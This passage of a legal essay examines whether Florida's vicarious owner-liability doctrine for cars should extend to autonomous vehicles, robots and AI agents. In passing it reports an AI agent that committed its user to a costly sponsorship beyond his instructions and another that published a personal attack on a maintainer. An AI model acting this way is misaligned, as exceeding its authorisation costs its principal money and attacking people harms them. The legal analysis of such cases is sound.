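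The insurance rules are clearer. The Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; insurance requirements* (2025) requires a fully autonomous car working for a ride network to have at least $1 million of primary liability cover for death, injury and property damage. The car's owner, the network or both can buy it. The Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; insurance requirements* (2020) also required the owner of any other fully autonomous car to show that he or she could pay $1 million towards liability for a crash. That requirement expired on 1 January 2024, and private owners now have no special minimum.

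The cap on owners' liability might not help them either, because it protects people who lend their cars, and an owner who switches on her car's driving system has arguably not lent it to anyone. If a court held her liable on the ground that she had entrusted the car to the system, it should presumably also treat that as a loan and apply the cap, but nothing in section 316.85 requires it to.

### Sellwood's case against owner liability

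Sellwood argues that the owner should not be liable unless they override the system or modify the car. She assumes a car that has no defects and can drive itself in all conditions. Its owner is then a passenger who can do nothing to prevent a crash, so liability would not make anyone more careful. She also argues that liability would discourage people from buying the cars, and cites a 2013 forecast from the Eno Center for Transportation, a research group, that American roads would have 21,700 fewer deaths a year if 90% of vehicles were autonomous.

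She also argues that owner-consent statutes, which she calls permissive use statutes, do not suit automated cars. Legislators passed them because a borrower may have no insurance, but an automated car is its own driver, so insuring the car insures the driver. And since using the car always means permitting it to drive, the owner would be liable on every trip.

The point about control is right, but it also applies to much of the existing doctrine. Robert Christensen had no key to the car his wife was driving when she killed a man, and a father who lends his son a car cannot brake for him from home. The rule's main purpose is compensation, and a passive owner can still pay or carry insurance. A lender can, however, refuse to lend to someone he thinks reckless, and Sellwood's owner has no such power. The buyer of an automated car chooses a model once and largely has to trust the manufacturer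 about how well it drives.

Owners also control more than she allows. They can neglect the tyres or let dirt build up on a sensor, and on some cars they may be able to put off a software update. Florida's 2019 law excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destination from its definition of the driving task, so people still make those decisions. An owner might also send the car onto roads or into weather its system wasn't designed for. In each case, though, the owner has been careless and is liable for ordinary negligence without the doctrine. When a well-kept car, used as intended, drives badly, only the need for a solvent payer, and not the owner's control, can explain why the owner should pay.

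Sellwood's argument about insurance fails on that point because liability insurance pays only when the insured person is liable. If the law makes nobody liable for a defect-free car's bad driving, the policy pays the cyclist nothing, however large it is. Her long-term proposal would make the car itself liable through a structure like a corporation's, which somebody, most likely the owner, would have to fund. The owner also would not be liable for every trip in any meaningful sense. Under the human-driver test, the owner would pay only when the car drove worse than a careful person.

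The effect on sales is uncertain but probably smaller than she feared. Most people drive their own cars and already pay for their own bad driving through insurance. She quotes an estimate by the consultancy KPMG that the cost of an average accident could rise from almost $14,000 to roughly $35,000 by 2040, because the equipment is expensive. But WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026) reports an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety finding that would more than offset this increase. If crashes fell by 68% and each cost two and a half times as much, the total cost would fall by about a fifth. This is a rough calculation, and a privately owned car may not do as well as Waymo's fleet.

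Sellwood's stronger argument is that a family car earns its owner nothing. A manufacturer, unlike a family, can spread the cost of crashes over everyone who buys its cars. That is a good reason for the manufacturer to bear the final cost, but not for making the injured cyclist prove a case against it before anyone pays. The owner's insurer could pay first and then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

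### Robotaxi fleets

Sellwood's objections largely do not apply when one company owns the cars, runs the service and develops the driving system. Such a company can spread the cost of crashes through fares, and it has far more power to prevent them than a family that owns one car. Fernandez reports that Waymo stopped highway trips in Miami and elsewhere in May 2026, after 13 incidents in which its cars had entered closed construction zones on highways. In June the regulator announced a recall of 3,871 robotaxis, which Waymo could carry out with a remote software update.

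The doctrine is a poor fit for a company that runs a fleet of its own cars with its own software, because the company has not entrusted the cars to anyone. The passenger only chooses where to go. But the victim also needs the doctrine less, because they can sue the company for designing, maintaining or deploying the system carelessly. Owner liability would mainly save the victim from having to find out what went wrong inside the company.

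The doctrine would matter more if different companies owned and operated the cars, but the federal Graves Amendment could then protect a firm that leased the cars to the operator. The original carmaker also has some protection. Waymo's car in the Miami Beach crash was a Jaguar, and under the Florida Senate's *Exemption from liability for manufacturer when third party converts vehicle* (2024), a carmaker is not liable for defects that another firm introduced when it made the car autonomous.

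For now, a claim begins with Waymo. Fernandez describes how people involved in a crash can reach the company by phone, email or online form, or by scanning a code on the car's front doors, and the company sends a representative to the scene. Waymo gives passengers limited medical coverage regardless of fault, but this coverage doesn't extend to a cyclist outside the car. A Miami lawyer told the local press that a case could become a products liability claim if a defect had contributed to the crash.

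The first dispute will often be about what happened. On 22 November 2026, a Waymo and a police car collided in Miami's Little Havana, and a passenger went to hospital. Waymo said its car had been waiting at a traffic light when another vehicle pushed the police car into it. The Machine Record's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Miami police cruiser collided in Little Havana* (2026) noted that police were still investigating.

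Products liability might not remain available on the same terms. In 2026 Senator Leek introduced a bill, the Florida Senate's *An act relating to liability of advanced driving system manufacturers and developers* (2026), to bar most claims about a driving system's design or performance. A victim would have needed clear and convincing evidence of one of a few exceptions, such as a known manufacturing defect in the hardware or deliberate concealment of a dangerous fault. An ordinary software error would rarely have qualified. The bill died in committee in March, according to the Florida Senate's *Liability of Advanced Driving System Manufacturers and Developers* (2026).

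Leek's bill listed the kinds of claim it would bar, including negligence and strict products liability, but did not mention an owner's vicarious liability. If the bill had passed, victims of a robotaxi crash would have had good reason to sue the company as the car's owner, and a Florida court might have had to decide whether software can be the negligent driver that the doctrine requires.

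## Should owners and operators of other AI systems be liable in the same way?

Hardly anyone who writes about AI liability mentions the Florida doctrine, and no scholar appears to have proposed it by name as a template for AI or robots. The nearest match is a Florida Senate bill, *An act relating to drones* (2016), which declared drones dangerous instrumentalities and required their owners and operators to take reasonable care. According to WFSU (2016), a public broadcaster, the sponsor, Senator Diaz de la Portilla, explained that the owner would be responsible for the negligence of anyone allowed to use the drone. But a duty of reasonable care is ordinary negligence, so any vicarious liability would have had to come from the "dangerous instrumentality" label alone.

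Jeff Garvin, a pilot and lawyer, liked the idea of classifying drones as dangerous instrumentalities because people treat them as toys and lend them out without much supervision. William Large of the Florida Justice Reform Institute objected that there was too little case law on drones to classify them. This objection is weak, since Florida's judges had little case law to support them when they classified cars in 1920. Pendas Law reports that the bill never became law.

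### Lior and Huberman

Two scholars derive similar rules from respondeat superior. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues that an AI system's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts, should be strictly liable for the harm it does. The system has no money, so an injured person can recover only from the principal. The principal can also train and monitor the system, insure against accidents and decide how much to use it.

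The principal can be hard to identify. Under Israel's agency statute, it would be whoever sent the system on the task. Under American law, it would be whoever is best able to monitor and direct the system. Lior prefers the American approach because an AI system serves its principal continuously rather than for a single task. She rejects any rule that names the liable party in advance. At first, the principal will more often be the designer or manufacturer, and as use spreads, it will more often be the operator or owner. If several people share control, each is liable for the full amount.

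Lior applies this to a security robot that runs over a small child in a shopping centre's car park. If the centre owns the robot, chooses its route and can monitor it remotely, the centre is the principal. The designer shares the liability if it knew about the malfunction and failed to update the software, which makes the designer's liability depend on fault under a rule meant to apply without it.

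*A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) would hold the deployer liable when a machine does something that would be a tort if a person did it, and the harm is a characteristic risk of the machine's task. The first condition resembles Florida's requirement that the driver be negligent. Under the second, a deployer would be liable if an automated car drove badly, but perhaps not if the car started its engine in a garage, as an experiment in saving energy, and a passenger died of carbon monoxide poisoning. Huberman leaves open whether the deployer is the user or the manufacturer, treating this as a separate policy question, though it is the main question for anyone deciding whether to buy such a machine.

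Both rules differ from Florida's, which makes owners liable if they permitted the use of the car, whatever the purpose of the trip. Under Huberman's rule, liability depends on the assigned task. Lior thinks an AI system can never act for its own purposes, because it has no private life, so she reaches Florida's result for a different reason. But Robert Christensen, who was liable for his wife's driving only because his name was on the title, would probably not have been liable under Lior's control test.

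Other writers treat AI itself as the danger. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that AI is an abnormally dangerous activity that warrants strict liability, since even its creators admit they don't know what it can do. Huberman disagrees, because some autonomous machines should be safer than the people they replace. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) borrows from Britain's Animals Act 1971 and would make a user liable for an AI agent known to be a "dangerous species". It concedes that a user whose agent had never misbehaved might escape liability. Under Florida's doctrine, a car owner can be liable even for a borrower's first accident.

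### Danger, ownership and entrustment

Applying the doctrine to AI would require deciding which systems are dangerous. Florida's factors, which include weight and speed, work fairly well for robots. A heavy robot patrolling a public car park is comparable to a golf cart, while a small robotic vacuum cleaner isn't. The factors are harder to apply to an AI agent that sends emails, because it has no weight or speed.

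Identifying the owner of an AI system is harder. Suppose one firm trains a model, another builds it into a booking service, and a customer gives it a task. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer arguably owns the machine and permits everyone else to use it, like the rental firms in *Lynch* and *Susco*. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the customer runs a copy at home, the customer looks more like the owner. Liability for the same mistake would then depend on where the software was running, which seems arbitrary.

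A robot is a simpler case because it has a body that somebody owns and can lend, even if its software is only licensed. For software alone, the deployer seems the best substitute for an owner, since it chooses how the software is used and usually earns money from that use. A recent California law, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a complete defence, as Yao (2026) explains in *Acting with AI*. The claimant still has to establish why that defendant should pay.

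Lending a robot is entrustment in the ordinary Florida sense. What an owner has consented to is less clear when an AI agent exceeds its instructions. Yao describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay that much, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

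Yao would use the log of the exchanges to find where an agent left its authorised task. If the agent had strayed on its own, Yao would treat this like an employee's frolic and look to strict products liability. Florida's courts, by contrast, keep a car's owner liable when the driver disobeys, because under *Susco* the owner's private restrictions don't affect the victim's claim. Heyneman's problem was an unwanted contract, but if a robot had injured someone after ignoring its owner's instructions, *Susco*'s reasoning would leave the owner liable. Hacking is closer to theft, which ends an owner's liability in Florida. Lior would also usually spare the owner of a hacked system, and would hold its designer, programmer or manufacturer liable instead.

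### A borrowed household robot

In a hypothetical case, a woman lends her household robot to an uninsured neighbour. He carelessly orders it to carry a wardrobe downstairs while a visitor is standing below. The visitor suffers $2 million of harm, including $1.2 million in economic loss such as medical bills and lost earnings. The table assumes that Florida's rules for cars apply to robots and that the owner had no reason to distrust the neighbour.

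| Rule | Owner owes | Visitor can seek only from the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Florida doctrine without a cap | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| Florida doctrine with the cap for natural persons | $600,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Florida doctrine, owner is a company that is not a lessor | $2,000,000 | $0 |

The $600,000 is the statutory maximum that Keith Lambert owed, and it covers only half of the visitor's economic loss. If the neighbour had carried $500,000 of insurance, the owner would have owed only the basic $100,000, and the visitor could still have collected $600,000 in total. Under the cap, the owner therefore pays in place of the insurance that the borrower should have had.

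If the owner had known that the neighbour was reckless with machines, she could be liable for negligent entrustment, and the cap would not protect her. If the neighbour had been careful and the robot had dropped the wardrobe because of a software error, there would again be no negligent user whose fault the doctrine could attribute to the owner.

### Can the owner make the system safer?

The usual objection to owner liability, that only the developer can correct the software, matters when the software is at fault. It doesn't apply to the claim in the invented case, where the neighbour was the careless one. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that if nobody could practicably have prevented the harm, making the human principal pay deters nothing and may seem unfair. It proposes putting AI agents into limited-liability companies called A-corps, with human owners still liable under existing legal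 doctrines in many cases where they could have prevented the harm.

Lior replies that owners control how much they use a system. A firm that runs a thousand delivery robots instead of a hundred creates roughly ten times the risk, even if it maintains every robot perfectly. Under negligence law, it pays nothing for the extra accidents so long as it is careful. Strict liability makes the firm count those accidents as a cost. This is a good argument for holding fleet owners strictly liable, but it is weaker for a family with one robot, which has much less use to adjust.

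An owner who has paid the victim could try to recover the money from the developer. But *Agents Aren't Agents*, a draft paper on AI and agency law, points out that AI providers often use their terms of service to require arbitration, bar class actions and cap their liability. A household might pay for a developer's mistake and then find that it had signed away its claim. If legislators want owners to pay first, they should stop developers from using such terms against those owners.

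### Harm without physical danger

Many AI systems can't physically strike anyone, so the doctrine has little to offer the people they harm. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after its code contribution was rejected. According to Yao, the agent's operator had given it broad freedom and hadn't read the post. Such a post could seriously damage someone's reputation, but that harm doesn't come from the weight, speed and mechanism of a machine.

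Removing the requirement of physical danger would do little to help people who lose only money. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss between strangers. In the paper's example, a stock trader's parrot escapes and says clever-sounding things about the market, and someone who loses money by following its advice has no claim against the trader. Vicarious liability wouldn't help either, because an AI agent's owner would owe nothing for the agent's advice if a human who carelessly gave the same advice would owe nothing.

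Fraud is different, because a human fraudster would be liable. Ramakrishnan accepts that vicarious liability has an advantage here. Copying the Florida rule exactly might lose some of that advantage, because Florida excuses an owner when a driver uses the car as a weapon in a way the owner couldn't have foreseen.

Courts have begun to deal with some of these harms by other means. *Whodunit?* (Pearson, 2026) cites a 2024 ruling that the software company Workday could be liable for discrimination by its AI hiring tools. In Florida, a mother sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI over her fourteen-year-old son's suicide. The law firm Anderson Kill reports that in May 2025 a federal court let most of the case proceed and found that she had plausibly alleged that the chatbot was a product. Neither claim depended on a dangerous machine or an owner who had lent it to someone. The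 Florida model is better kept for machines that can physically injure people.

### Loyalty and the fear of punishment

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, point out that people can trust human agents they don't watch closely because the law imposes duties on those agents and holds them to account. *Agents Aren't Agents*, apparently an anonymous draft of the same work, argues that this doesn't work for AI agents. An AI agent takes instructions from the firm that trains its model, the firm that hosts it, the firm that builds a service around it and the user, so it can't be loyal to the user alone. It also has no assets, career or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability can't discipline it directly.

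This is a serious problem for anyone who expects an AI agent to behave like a faithful employee. It is less of a problem for Lior's proposal, which depends on pressure on the principal. Lior also accepts that the analogy is imperfect and relies more on the strict liability behind it. The Florida doctrine doesn't assume loyalty, as the case of Barrow's private errand shows.

According to the draft, protecting third parties is a major and often overlooked purpose of agency law. If an AI agent can't pay damages or be deterred by them, the victim has more need of a human who can. The draft also notes that it is hard to choose that human when four parties have shaped the agent's behaviour. Lior would make everyone with enough control liable for the whole amount, which helps the victim but could leave a small deployer paying for a large developer's error.

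### Would better negligence law be enough?

Ramakrishnan would rather extend negligence law than make developers vicariously liable for their models. Under his proposal, developers would owe a duty of care for economic and emotional harm when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. When a model does something like an intentional tort or crime, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect, the victim could also take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless.

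He argues that vicarious liability makes the court judge the model's conduct when it should judge the developer's. Suppose a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer connected it to an unreliable database. The model may have behaved reasonably on the information it had, but the developer may still have been careless. Vicarious liability could also distort safety work. A developer might train a model to refuse suspicious requests because that makes the model look careful, even if checking users' identities would prevent at least as much misuse.

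He also doubts that courts can say what counts as negligence by software. Comparing a diagnostic model with human doctors becomes circular once nearly all the doctors use that model. If a general-purpose assistant runs a house and burns it down, courts have no obvious human or machine to compare it with. This is a strong objection to extending the human-driver test to other AI systems, because driving is an unusually easy case for such comparisons.

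Ramakrishnan's arguments are weaker against holding owners liable. They concern developers of general-purpose models, and most of his examples show that vicarious liability can't replace negligence, but Florida already lets victims pursue both. Where a human borrower is careless, as in the invented case, the jury can judge an ordinary person's conduct. His own test of legitimate safety expectations also needs some standard for how well software should perform. A jury could still find that the developer had taken enough care, and the victim would then recover nothing from the developer.

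Negligence claims against the developer of a physical robot can therefore coexist with vicarious liability for its owner. Ramakrishnan's approach looks better for software without a body, because it covers losses that the Florida rule was not designed to address. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) likewise thinks tort law needs targeted refinements rather than an overhaul.

### Missing owners and compulsory insurance

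Owner liability is useless if nobody can find the owner or the owner has no money. *Python Hunting* (Stone and Stone, 2025) compares abandoned robots with the Burmese pythons that pet owners and breeders probably released into Florida's Everglades. By the time the snakes had become a serious problem, there was nobody to sue. Similarly, a delivery robot could keep operating after its owner had disclaimed it or lost control of it.

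They suggest recording every owner from the manufacturer to the final user and tagging risky robots with something like a car's number plate. A regulator could test whether an owner still had control of a robot by requiring the owner to give it an instruction and seeing whether it obeyed. To cover compensation, they propose insurance like that required for cars, or a bond (money deposited in advance) for each robot.

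Insurance solves the problem of the penniless owner only if the law also keeps someone liable. Florida's treatment of title would help, because an owner who walks away from a car still owns it. A similar rule could hold the last registered owner of a robot responsible until that person transferred it or had it destroyed. Insurance can also lapse, as it had in *Kraemer*. A bond avoids that risk, though it ties up money and may be far too small for an injury like the visitor's. Registration would be much harder for software that anyone can copy in seconds.

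The European Parliament proposed a similar combination in October 2020. Operators of high-risk AI systems would have been strictly liable and required to carry insurance, with caps of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses. The proposal defined an operator by control over the system's risks and benefit from its use, so a borrower might have qualified instead of the owner. The EU later focused on producers. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The European Commission withdrew a separate, fault-based proposal on AI liability in 2025. Under the directive, people injured by defective AI can claim compensation without proving carelessness. But if the household robot worked properly and the neighbour misused it, the producer would owe the visitor nothing,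 and the directive would not make the owner pay either.
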